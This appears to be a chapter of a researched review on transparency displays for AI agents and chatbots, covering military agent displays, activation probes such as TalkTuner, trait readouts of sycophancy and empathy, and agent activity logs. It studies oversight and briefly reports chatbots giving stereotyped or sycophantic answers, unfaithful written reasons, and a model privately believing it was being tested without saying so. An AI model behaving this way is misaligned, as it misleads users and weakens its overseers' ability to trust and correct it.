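*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model for the US Army that sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its forecast, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

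One of their examples is IMPACT, a Department of Defense project in which a single operator supervises several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The operator or the agent picks a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre, and the software turns it into a detailed plan. Suppose the operator of such a system wants a closer look at a truck parked near a military base, and the agent recommends sending drone B although drone A is nearer. The situation is invented, but the graphics are ones that Chen and colleagues describe.

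| Level | On the screen | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dashed line on the map from drone B to the truck, with B's fuel, speed and altitude | What the agent proposes |
| 2 | A large but faded icon for drone A, and a smaller, solid one for drone B | A would arrive sooner but lacks the right camera |
| 3 | An arrival time, a chance of success, a wide band around the route, and a yellow mark beside the weather report | What the agent expects, and that it is relying on old weather data |

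An operator who sees only level 1 might sensibly override the recommendation because it looks like a mistake. Level 2 explains the choice. Level 3 may then give the operator a good reason to hesitate if the weather has changed since the report.

Chen and colleagues' levels can be used separately, unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, each of which depends on the one before. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the forecast. The model is therefore a checklist of what a display might contain. Chen and colleagues left it to experiments to determine how much each level helps.

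Level 3, the agent's forecasts, is probably the hardest to display well, because people misread probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. Chen and colleagues suggest using graphics and ranges instead of single numbers, and giving military operators the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. But they also cite research in which people avoided risks when a choice was described in terms of success and sought them when it was described in terms of loss. The wording of a forecast can therefore influence the decision even when the number is accurate.

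Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept the agent's good plans and reject its bad ones. They also count cases where the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one, which simple acceptance rates don't show. They don't expect trust to rise with transparency, since a display that shows the agent is unreliable should lower it.

### Students judging an agent's plans

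*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with college students who directed a mixed group of vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, one with level 1 information, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. The agent's first choice was wrong in three missions of every block, so a student who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

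*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research based on the model, reports that students were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels of information (the agent's plans, reasons and forecasts). The extra information did not slow them down or increase the workload they reported.

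The agent was wrong because it had not considered outside information that the students had, such as the commander's intentions. Displayed reasons are well suited to exposing such errors, because a student who saw the agent's reasons could notice what was missing. They would help less if the error lay in data that the operator could not check.

A follow-up study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3. Participants defending a base saw levels 1 and 2 alone, with forecasts added, or with both forecasts and uncertainty added. They again performed best with the most information and reported no increase in workload, but this time they took significantly longer to respond.

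The layout may explain the delay. Mercado and colleagues conveyed the information through text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map, as text and sliding scales, so participants had to look away from the map to read it. Each added level gave them more to read.

Participants' trust in the agent rose with transparency in both experiments, although the agent was no more reliable. By Chen and colleagues' own standard, this added trust is not a benefit, and the important result is that participants made better decisions. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper, reported that showing uncertainty could reduce trust and make the display seem less usable. Better decisions may justify these drawbacks.

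These results are more favourable than those for displays of confidence alone, such as the label Tatasciore and colleagues tested. Participants in the follow-up saw the agent's uncertainty together with its reasons and forecasts, which may have helped them tell what the agent was unsure about.

### When more explanation made people worse

The 2018 review also describes two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Participants guided the convoy while doing several other tasks. Some received only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a new route. Others also received the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third version of the notice also included how long ago the information had arrived, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

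In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who received the reason were less complacent and chose better routes than those who received only the notice, and they did not report a higher workload. Participants who also saw the time did about as badly as those who received only the notice, and both groups trusted the agent more than those who saw the reason without the time.

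Giving a fog report's age as "1 hour" is ambiguous, because the reader has to work out what it implies for the route. Participants with several other tasks may not have had enough attention to spare for this. The age could still be useful to an operator with time to think about it, since an old report is less reliable than a new one. The result therefore counts against ambiguous details more than against detail in general.

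In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons gave no general benefit. The reasons seemed to worsen performance among people who had described themselves as prone to complacency, while others were largely unaffected. Participants presumably needed the agent's reasons less because they could compare the routes themselves.

A third line of research concerned a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants to watch a simulated scene for threats while monitoring the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display, which added reasons, then forecasts, then uncertainty. Questions during the task tested what participants knew about the robot.

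| Question about the robot | Effect of adding forecasts to levels 1 and 2 | Effect of then adding uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| What is its current state? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Why is it doing this? | Better answers | No further gain |
| What will it do next? | Better answers | No further gain |

Forecasts improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons as well as their ability to anticipate its actions. For example, a forecast that the robot would run low on power could explain why it had taken a shorter route. Information at one level of a display can therefore improve awareness at another level. The gain in understanding was modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variance. Workload did not differ between versions of the display.

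### A systematic review and a test with Army pilots

Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir published a systematic review of this research in 2024, covering 17 experiments. They found that awareness and performance tended to be better with more transparent agents. When people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals, these gains generally came without a higher workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. Integration could explain why response times differed between the two student experiments.

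A recent US Army experiment appears to contradict the review. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues concluded that a transparent display increased pilots' workload and reduced their awareness. They advise the Army to use opaque displays by default and to show the automation's reasoning only on demand, in training or during quieter phases of flight.

The 24 participants were Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flying hours. On a desktop simulator, each pilot did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software either took over a task or offered to, depending on the experimental condition. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software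 either gave a task back or offered to.

The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload over the previous 10 seconds, a forecast for the next five seconds and the limits that would trigger a change. Pilots could also partly adjust how the software made its decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches that controlled the automation. Each pilot used both displays, with voluntary and with forced handovers, in four 10-minute sessions.

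The averages Vogl and colleagues publish don't match their conclusions. The table combines the voluntary and forced sessions and restores the performance scores to their original direction, so higher scores are better.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | < 0.001 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
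| Perceiving the current state (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.198 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | < 0.001 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | 0.001 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | 0.765 |

Pilots with the transparent display were worse at understanding the situation but much better at anticipating what came next. They also multitasked more efficiently and responded slightly better to the warning lights. Pilots rated their workload almost the same with both displays.

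Vogl and colleagues' conclusions probably rest on misreading the signs in their results. They reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant a higher workload, then merged several measures into combined scores. Anticipation had a negative weight in the combined awareness score, so a higher total went with worse anticipation. The opaque display scored higher, and they interpreted this as evidence that it helped pilots anticipate events. Reversing the performance scores made the workload results easy to misread in the same way.

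If the published averages are correct, the experiment's results are mixed but mostly favour the transparent display, and they do not support making opaque displays the default. The gain in anticipation also needs some caution, because at least one question was not about the automation but about how many seconds remained until the next request to rate workload.

The comparison between voluntary and forced handovers is easier to interpret. Pilots averaged 0.84 for understanding when they decided whether to hand over a task, compared with 0.64 when the software decided. Their radio scores averaged 69 instead of 44. Part of the gain in understanding may come from memory, since one question asked which tasks had been automated, and people tend to remember switches they made themselves. The radio scores may also depend on when pilots chose to let the software handle the radio.

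Vogl and colleagues also found that pilots looked less at automated tasks after voluntary handovers, and interpreted this as better-calibrated trust. But the software performed most tasks at a level of only about 80%, so the pilots could also have become complacent. Muir and Moray's finding that operators who trust automation monitor it less is consistent with either explanation.

### Seeing information and having to use it

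A voluntary handover makes pilots think about the automation before they use it. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested a milder way to make people engage, by asking them questions about what was on the screen.

Participants recruited online decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Some first saw information about the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Others saw the same information and had to answer a multiple-choice question about each part. A control group saw none of it.

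All participants then saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, including its speed, heating and acceleration. Half only looked at the charts, while the other half had to mark each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Participants made a provisional decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Each did this ten times after six practice rounds.

Srivastava and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 90 people in each run. In the first run, the AI's recommendation was always right. Participants who had seen the conditions made better provisional decisions than the control group (p = 0.0001). Once they saw the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. The reliable AI made up for the control group's lack of information, so final accuracy alone would not have shown how much that group depended on the AI.

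In the second run, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in a particular kind of weather. Participants with more information about the conditions agreed less often with its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). In the group that had to answer questions about the conditions, agreement fell substantially but was still around 40%.

Having to mark the charts made no significant difference to decisions in either run, and participants who did so tended to report more mental demand and frustration. It is less clear whether answering questions about the conditions was better than just seeing them. Participants who answered questions agreed with wrong recommendations least often, but the statistical test compared all three groups at once, so it shows that information about the conditions mattered, not that the questions added anything.

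The design also gave participants who saw the conditions a second advantage. After judging whether the conditions were risky, they learned the AI's own judgement of the risk, which was always correct, even in the run where its landing recommendations often failed. Learning that the conditions were risky gave them good reason to doubt a recommendation to land. The control group received neither the weather information nor the AI's risk judgement.

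The experiment therefore supports giving supervisors independent information about the situation more than it supports explaining an AI's reasoning or making people interact with it. It is consistent with the fact-checking experiments described earlier, where search results and evidence also let people reach their own conclusions.

In the second run, participants who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but their trust in its capabilities did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.48).

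### Short simulations and inexperienced operators

Most of these participants were new to the task and did it for a short time. Mercado and colleagues tested students, while Srivastava and colleagues' participants completed ten trials and needed no relevant experience. Vogl and colleagues' pilots had thousands of flying hours, but the desktop simulation was unfamiliar to them. None of these studies can show whether operators still read an agent's reasons after months of working with it.

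Inexperience could bias the results in either direction. Novices know little about an agent beyond what the display shows, so they may gain more from seeing the agent's reasons than experts who can already predict what it will do. But novices may also read the display slowly and not know which details matter. Balfe and colleagues' study of railway signallers suggests that experts value this information too, though it doesn't show how much a display of reasons would improve their decisions.

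The high error rates in these experiments are probably a more serious problem. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, and Srivastava and colleagues' AI was wrong in 40% of trials in the second run. If reading an agent's reasons takes five extra seconds per plan and 37.5% of plans are bad, an operator spends about 13 seconds reading for each bad plan. If only 1% are bad, the operator spends more than eight minutes reading for each one, almost all of it on plans that were right. An operator may reasonably stop reading in that case, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

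Some agents also act too fast for anyone to approve each plan. The National Academies note that in such operations nobody expects people to step in before an error occurs, and that they can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. A display for that purpose would have to summarise many decisions and show patterns in them, but these experiments tested displays that explained one decision at a time.

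The experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent's displayed reasons are the ones it acted on. To control what participants saw, Mercado and colleagues used a simulated agent, and Srivastava and colleagues fixed the AI's answers in advance. When a planner works through explicit constraints, designers can keep its display valid by showing the constraints it used. They cannot rely on this method for agents built on language models, because the reasons those agents write down may not be the ones that produced their actions.

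## Live displays of a chatbot's internal state

A chatbot's internal state can provide evidence of how it reached an answer, in addition to the reasons it writes down. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by passing long lists of numbers called activations through a stack of layers. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers. Several researchers have turned them into live displays beside the chat window, so people can watch a state that the text may not reveal. The bispectral index was a similar attempt using brain waves.

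### Instruments for chatbots

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that a sophisticated AI system needs instruments, just as a car needs a fuel gauge and an oven needs a thermometer. They conjectured that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with, and that designers could find and display these models. They thought the network's models of its user and of itself were likely to matter in almost any system.

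ChatGPT's Portuguese can reveal part of its model of the user, because Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. In one conversation, ChatGPT used the masculine while advising a user on formal clothes, then switched to the feminine when she mentioned wearing a dress. In English, the same assumption could shape the advice without showing in the grammar. A gauge of the system's model of itself might show whether the chatbot is writing like a novel or a newspaper, which would help a reader decide how far to believe it.

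Viégas and Wattenberg wanted designers to show such readings even if they were unstable. On a Tesla's touchscreen, nearby cars sometimes jump between lanes while the Tesla waits at a light, which reminds the driver that the system tracks other cars imperfectly. The driver can look through the windscreen and see that those cars are standing still, but a chatbot's user has no other view of the network and so cannot tell an unstable reading from a real change in the chatbot.

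The essay was openly speculative. Its authors had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in a large system.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

A year later, Viégas and Wattenberg were part of a team that built TalkTuner, a working display of the user model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. (This is Yida Chen's group, not the one behind the three levels of agent transparency.) Beside an ordinary chat window, TalkTuner showed the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the chatbot appeared to attribute to the user, each with a confidence percentage. The readings updated as the conversation went on.

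To get the readings, the team needed conversations in which they knew these facts about the user. They found no suitable collection, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as an adolescent or a woman. They fed these to LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model, and added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is". They then recorded each layer's activation, a list of 5,120 numbers, at the end of that sentence.

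To turn each list into a reading, a linear probe multiplied every number by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability. The team trained one probe for each category, adjusting the weights until the probe separated, say, adolescents from everyone else. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on imaginary conversations not used in training.

A probe can accurately detect information inside a chatbot without showing why the chatbot behaves as it does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes. For example, a chatbot may hold information about a user's age that plays no part in its answers. Probing with an unfinished sentence might also prompt the chatbot to make a guess it would not otherwise have made.

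Chen and colleagues addressed both doubts. They trained a second set of probes without the added sentence, and these were still right 91% to 96% of the time. They then used the probes' weights to push the chatbot's activations towards one category or another while it answered 30 questions per attribute. Given two answers to each question, GPT-4 matched them to the correct settings in 93% to 100% of cases with the second set of probes, and in 80% to 93% with the probes behind the display (guessing would give 50%). In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but answered that there were no direct flights when the user was set to low socioeconomic status.

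### What TalkTuner's users reported

Nineteen people, almost all of them students or researchers, tried TalkTuner. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using three versions of the chatbot: one without the display, one with it, and one that also had controls for changing the readings.

After six turns of conversation, the display matched the age, gender and education that participants had reported 78% of the time, well below its score on imaginary users. Over all turns, it was correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but this gap is very uncertain because the study had only eight men and 11 women.

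The display can correctly show what the chatbot assumes about a user even when that assumption is wrong. When one man received suggestions for dresses, the display showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman, which was a useful explanation of the advice. The 78% figure measures how well the chatbot and the probes together guessed facts about people. The experiments on changing the chatbot's answers are better evidence that the display served its purpose of showing what the chatbot assumed.

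Participants wanted to see the user model, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average. Five found it uncomfortable to see a machine's estimate of who they were, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half used the controls to find answers they considered biased. One participant asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot planned eight days. Three others got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Chatbots often vary their answers to a repeated question, so some of these differences may have been due to chance.

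Ten participants said that their trust depended on whether the display was right about them. This makes sense for advice about clothes but less sense for facts, since a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still be wrong about a museum's opening hours. Finding stereotyped answers often lowered trust. The study collected these reports through interviews and questionnaires, and did not test whether the display improved anyone's decisions.

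### How a trait reading is made

A user can at least confirm or correct a reading of their own age. Readings of the chatbot's own character are harder to check. The MIT Media Lab's Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, displayed six such traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sophistication and roboticness. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and other AI models to help prepare the material. For each trait, the method has five steps:

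1. Write five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour. In each pair, one prompt asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. Have the chatbot answer the same 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 400 replies, and record its activations. One question about empathy asks how it would support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Grade each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and discard replies that do not show what their prompt asked for.
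4. Average the activations over each reply, then over all the replies that show the trait, and separately over all those that show its opposite.
5. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers called the trait vector, **v**.

During a live chat, the software takes the activation **a** at the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot begins to reply. The score is:

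s = (**a** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

To find **a** · **v**, multiply each number in **a** by the matching number in **v** and add up the results. |**v**|² is **v** multiplied by itself in the same way. The score measures how far the activation extends in the direction of the trait, in units of the trait vector's length.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the activations average (3, 2, 1) for empathetic replies and (1, 1, 3) for unempathetic ones. Then **v** = (2, 1, −2) and |**v**|² = 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

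| Activation **a** | **a** · **v** | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, −1) | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 1.00 |
| (3, 2, 1), the empathetic average | 6 + 2 − 2 = 6 | 0.67 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 3), the unempathetic average | 2 + 1 − 6 = −3 | −0.33 |

The scores of the two averages always differ by exactly 1, because the formula divides by the size of the difference between the averages. Zero is not necessarily halfway between these scores. Here the midpoint is 0.17, so an activation exactly between the two groups would count as slightly empathetic.

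The midpoint can also be negative. Adding 2 to the third number in both averages leaves **v** the same, because the subtraction cancels it, but every score falls by 0.44 and the midpoint becomes −0.28. An activation halfway between empathetic and unempathetic would then show up as unempathetic.

Finally, the software rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It divides positive scores by the highest score found in simulated conversations, and negative scores by the magnitude of the lowest. This leaves zero where it was, and the published method has no step that moves it to the midpoint, although the display labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic".

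### A preview for people designing a chatbot

The same three researchers had first tried a display that did not change during the chat. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a sunburst diagram, a ring of wedges whose lengths showed how strongly the prompt activated each trait in a smaller Llama model. The others saw only a list of the traits. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for up to ten minutes and could revise the prompt.

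Before seeing any readings, participants predicted their chatbot's traits. Their predictions correlated positively with the readings for all 15 traits the researchers could analyse, but were significantly too high or too low for 11. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the readings indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

The researchers conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but some of the gap between users' predictions and the readings could be measurement error. When the researchers wrote prompts asking for a trait at five levels of strength, the level accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the best-measured trait, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making things up). Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

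The display did not change what people made. People who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who did not, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar readings. The display also did not make people more confident that they could predict unwanted behaviour, but they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

People with the display also trusted their chatbot more at the end (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042), which Karny and colleagues attribute to the display. The evidence is weak, because the change in trust over the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). If the display did raise trust, it did so without improving the chatbots, like display A in the inspector example.

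One participant's experience suggests how reading the diagram might be useful. The participant asked the chatbot for truth and honesty, saw from the diagram that the prompt had produced little of either, and then received false information from the chatbot.

### Two hundred and forty-six people and a display that moves

Chatbots can drift from their starting character over a long conversation, and a reading taken before the chat cannot show this. Karny and colleagues therefore compared three conditions in their 2026 experiment. A control group of 81 people had only a list of traits with definitions. Another 85 had a static sunburst chart calculated from the system prompt alone. The remaining 80 had a sunburst chart that updated after every message, with a panel that plotted one trait turn by turn.

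After each message, the updating display also picked the trait that had changed most, announced a "Behavioral Swing" in the chat and made the matching parts of the screen pulse. It did this however small the change was, so the announcements gave users little help in telling which turns mattered.

Each person completed two sessions, the first without a display so that the researchers could measure individual differences. The chatbot was an obedient assistant in one session and a bold character willing to play any role in the other, and the order varied. Participants read the chatbot's system prompt, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted about anything they liked for ten minutes, and then rated the traits again.

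The main outcome was calibration error. For each trait, the researchers rescaled the participant's rating to run from −1 to 1 and subtracted the display's reading. They then squared the six differences, averaged them and took the square root to get the root mean squared error. One large miss raises this error more than several small ones. If someone rates empathy at 1.0 when the reading is −0.38, and matches the readings on the other five traits, the error is √(1.38² ÷ 6) = 0.56.

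In the first session, when no one had a display, the average error was 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing character, measured after the chat against the average reading. In the second session, errors were lower with both displays together than with no display. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, in standard deviations. Negative values mean less error.

| Rating | Compared with the reading | Any display against none | Updating against static |
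|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the system prompt | −0.49 (p < 0.001) | Displays identical at this stage |
| After the chat | From the system prompt | −0.34 (p = 0.013) | Not significant |
| After the chat | At the last turn | −0.35 (p = 0.009) | Not significant |
| After the chat | Averaged over the chat | −0.36 (p = 0.008) | −0.32 (p = 0.037) |

Karny and colleagues treat the last row as the main result because they asked people to rate the chatbot after watching a whole conversation. Only that row shows a clear advantage for the updating display over the static one. Its p-value of 0.037 is modest support when two related measures show no clear difference, and the researchers acknowledge that future replications should preregister their predictions. Having a display helped mostly in conversations with the role-playing character, whose readings also moved slightly more in simulations.

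People with the updating display reported looking at it more often than those with the static one (d = 0.68). They found it more innovative but less clear.

Only the control group became significantly more confident in its ability to predict a chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046). The researchers suggest that the displays tempered overconfidence. This is plausible, but a significant rise in only one group does not establish that the groups differed, and the published results do not include a direct test of whether they did.

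### Scoring people against the display

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers scored participants against the same readings the display showed. If the readings were meaningless numbers, a participant who watched them and reported their average would have almost no error, while one who ignored them and read the chatbot's replies carefully would score badly. The display would appear to improve calibration even though it measured nothing. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had a similar problem when it checked one dead-reckoned position against another.

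The wording of the task makes this worse, because participants had to rate the "activation level" of each trait after the chat. The sunburst showed a percentage of activation when someone pointed at a wedge, so people with a display could reasonably think the question was about the display. The control group could judge only from the chatbot's words. Before the chat, people with a display could see it beside the rating form, and Karny and colleagues describe that first comparison mainly as a check that participants understood the diagram.

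The researchers reply that participants could not simply copy the answer when giving their ratings after the chat, because they had to judge the whole interaction by combining many readings into an overall impression. This is a fair answer to the objection that people read a single number off the screen. It may also explain why the updating display did better on the average reading than on the last one. But combining readings shows only that people followed the display over time, not that the readings were true.

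The static display required even less. One participant who had it, P234, used the chart to guide ratings and hardly changed them after the chat. By then, the chatbot's readings had moved well away from their starting values, towards honesty. P234's error was 0.83 against the average of the readings but only 0.50 against the starting values.

### What the validation covers

The case for the readings therefore rests on the researchers' separate validation. For each trait, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write ten system prompts at each of ten strength levels. They then ran Llama with these prompts on 20 questions and checked how closely the scores followed the levels. The levels explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for all six traits (R² ≥ 0.90), a clear improvement on the 2025 readings. Three people, one of them an author, also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from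 the intended levels by an average of about one point out of ten.

This is good evidence that the scores respond to what a system prompt asks for. But the researchers had built the vectors from system prompts that asked for the trait, so the test used the same kind of prompt. In the experiment itself, though, the system prompt stayed fixed during each chat, and the readings changed with the user's messages. The human raters judged the prompts, not the chatbot's replies, so their ratings did not test whether a chatbot with a high empathy reading writes more empathetically.

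R² also doesn't depend on where zero is on the scale. Adding 0.4 to every score leaves R² unchanged, because the scores still fit a straight line against the levels equally well. The same shift would change the calibration error and could change the label on the screen. The validation therefore supports comparisons such as "more empathetic than under the previous prompt" much better than it supports calling a chatbot unempathetic.

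The researchers did a second check that comes closer to a conversation. They simulated chats in which each message aimed to bring out one trait or its opposite, and measured how far the reading moved. These are the average changes for the assistant:

| Trait | Message aimed at the trait | Message aimed at its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | +0.66 | −0.12 |
| Robotic / human-like | +0.46 | −0.45 |
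| Sophisticated / simplistic | +0.39 | −0.22 |
| Romantic / platonic | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Toxic / respectful | +0.24 | −0.28 |
| Sycophantic / honest | +0.06 | −0.23 |

Every average moved in the intended direction, but messages meant to make the chatbot sycophantic moved the sycophancy reading by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulation does not show whether the messages failed to make the chatbot sycophantic or the reading failed to register it. Sycophancy is one of the traits users would most need a reliable warning about.

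### A kind reply with an unempathetic reading

Participant P224 had the updating display and talked to the role-playing character about making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the display but decided to rely on the chatbot's replies, confident that they were enough to tell whether it was honest or toxic. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The display's empathy reading, however, was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38 and falling to −0.64 on the sixth turn, which the display flagged.

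Karny and colleagues present this as a failure to use available information, and P224's error was among the largest in the group. They also accept that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. The study has no third source of evidence to show whether P224 or the reading was right.

The reading might have picked up something real. Karny and colleagues argue that a chatbot can decide to give in to a user's biases without its reply showing it, and measuring its activations could in principle detect that. But it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to lack empathy while writing kindly, unless the difference appeared in its later behaviour.

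Another, more ordinary explanation is that the vector partly separates factual replies from emotional ones. One of the prompts that defined the unempathetic end of the scale told the chatbot to respond with detachment, "focusing only on facts". Someone who asks how to get into audiobook narration needs a good deal of practical information, so a helpful and friendly answer could score as unempathetic. An uncentred zero could lower the reading further. Neither explanation has been tested against P224's conversation.

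Another participant's rating gives some support to the readings. P146 saw the static display, which showed slight empathy throughout. After P146 asked about retirement savings partway through, the hidden reading of the chatbot's activations dropped to −0.65 and stayed negative. P146 could not see this reading but, judging from the text, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7, consistent with the activations but not the display. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different ways of judging, so the cases do not show which pattern is more common.

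The first session provides broader evidence because nobody had a display. If the readings captured qualities that show in a chatbot's replies, ten minutes of reading those replies should have brought people's ratings closer to the readings. Instead, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues conclude that people cannot form an accurate picture of the model from its output. But the same numbers would result if the readings measured something other than what people mean by words such as "empathetic".

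Independent raters could help decide between these interpretations by reading the conversations and rating the chatbot's replies without seeing any scores. The researchers have published their code and data, so others could try this without running a new experiment. If the raters agreed with P224, the reading would be wrong about the text, although it might still reveal something the text does not show.

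Testing a reading of a hidden state requires a case in which the experimenter knows the true state. Schuller and colleagues created one by paralysing volunteers who were awake. To test a reading of sycophancy, an experimenter could ask a chatbot the same factual question twice, once plainly and once after the user has stated a wrong opinion. If the chatbot changes its answer to match the opinion, it has been sycophantic, even if its tone is neutral. A valid reading should be higher when the chatbot changes its answer this way than when it keeps its original answer. The experimenter could also push the activations along the trait vector, as TalkTuner's designers did with their probes, to see whether the vector affects behaviour.

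Ordinary users could not do any of this themselves. They would also depend on the company that runs the chatbot for the readings, and Karny and colleagues warn that a company could make its product look safer by understating its sycophancy on the display.

### How far developers rely on such readouts

AI companies have a growing reason to read their models' activations, because the models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team at the company is therefore giving more attention to monitoring activations directly.

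Some newer tools produce sentences instead of scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activation. The descriptions have revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not write this in its output. Like TalkTuner, they can also show a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it.

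A written description is easier to understand than a wedge on a sunburst chart, but no more certain to be true. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

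According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on its deployed models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Anthropic's investigators can treat a readout as a lead and look for other evidence before they act on it, whereas P224 had only ten minutes and a chat window when the reading disagreed with the text.

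## Watching AI agents through activity displays

Most people who supervise an AI agent have a record of what it did, such as the websites it opened, the forms it filled in and the code it changed, but no readout of its internal activations. An agent can order, delete or publish something before its supervisor reads about it, so it matters whether people can follow this record and spot problems.

### What the supervisor sees

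*Magentic-UI* (2025) introduced a prototype of the same name, which Microsoft Research built for studying how people oversee agents. The agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. Suppose a user asks it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The display has these parts:

| Part | What the user sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take, which the user can edit first | Agent's text |
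| Action list | A line of text for each action | Agent's text |
| Summaries | A short account of each group of actions | Agent's text |
| Live view | The browser as the agent uses it, which the user can take over | Browser |
| Screenshots | Regular pictures of the browser, linked to the action list | Browser |
| Approval request | A question before any action that the agent could not undo | Agent's text |
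| Final answer | The answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it | Agent's text |

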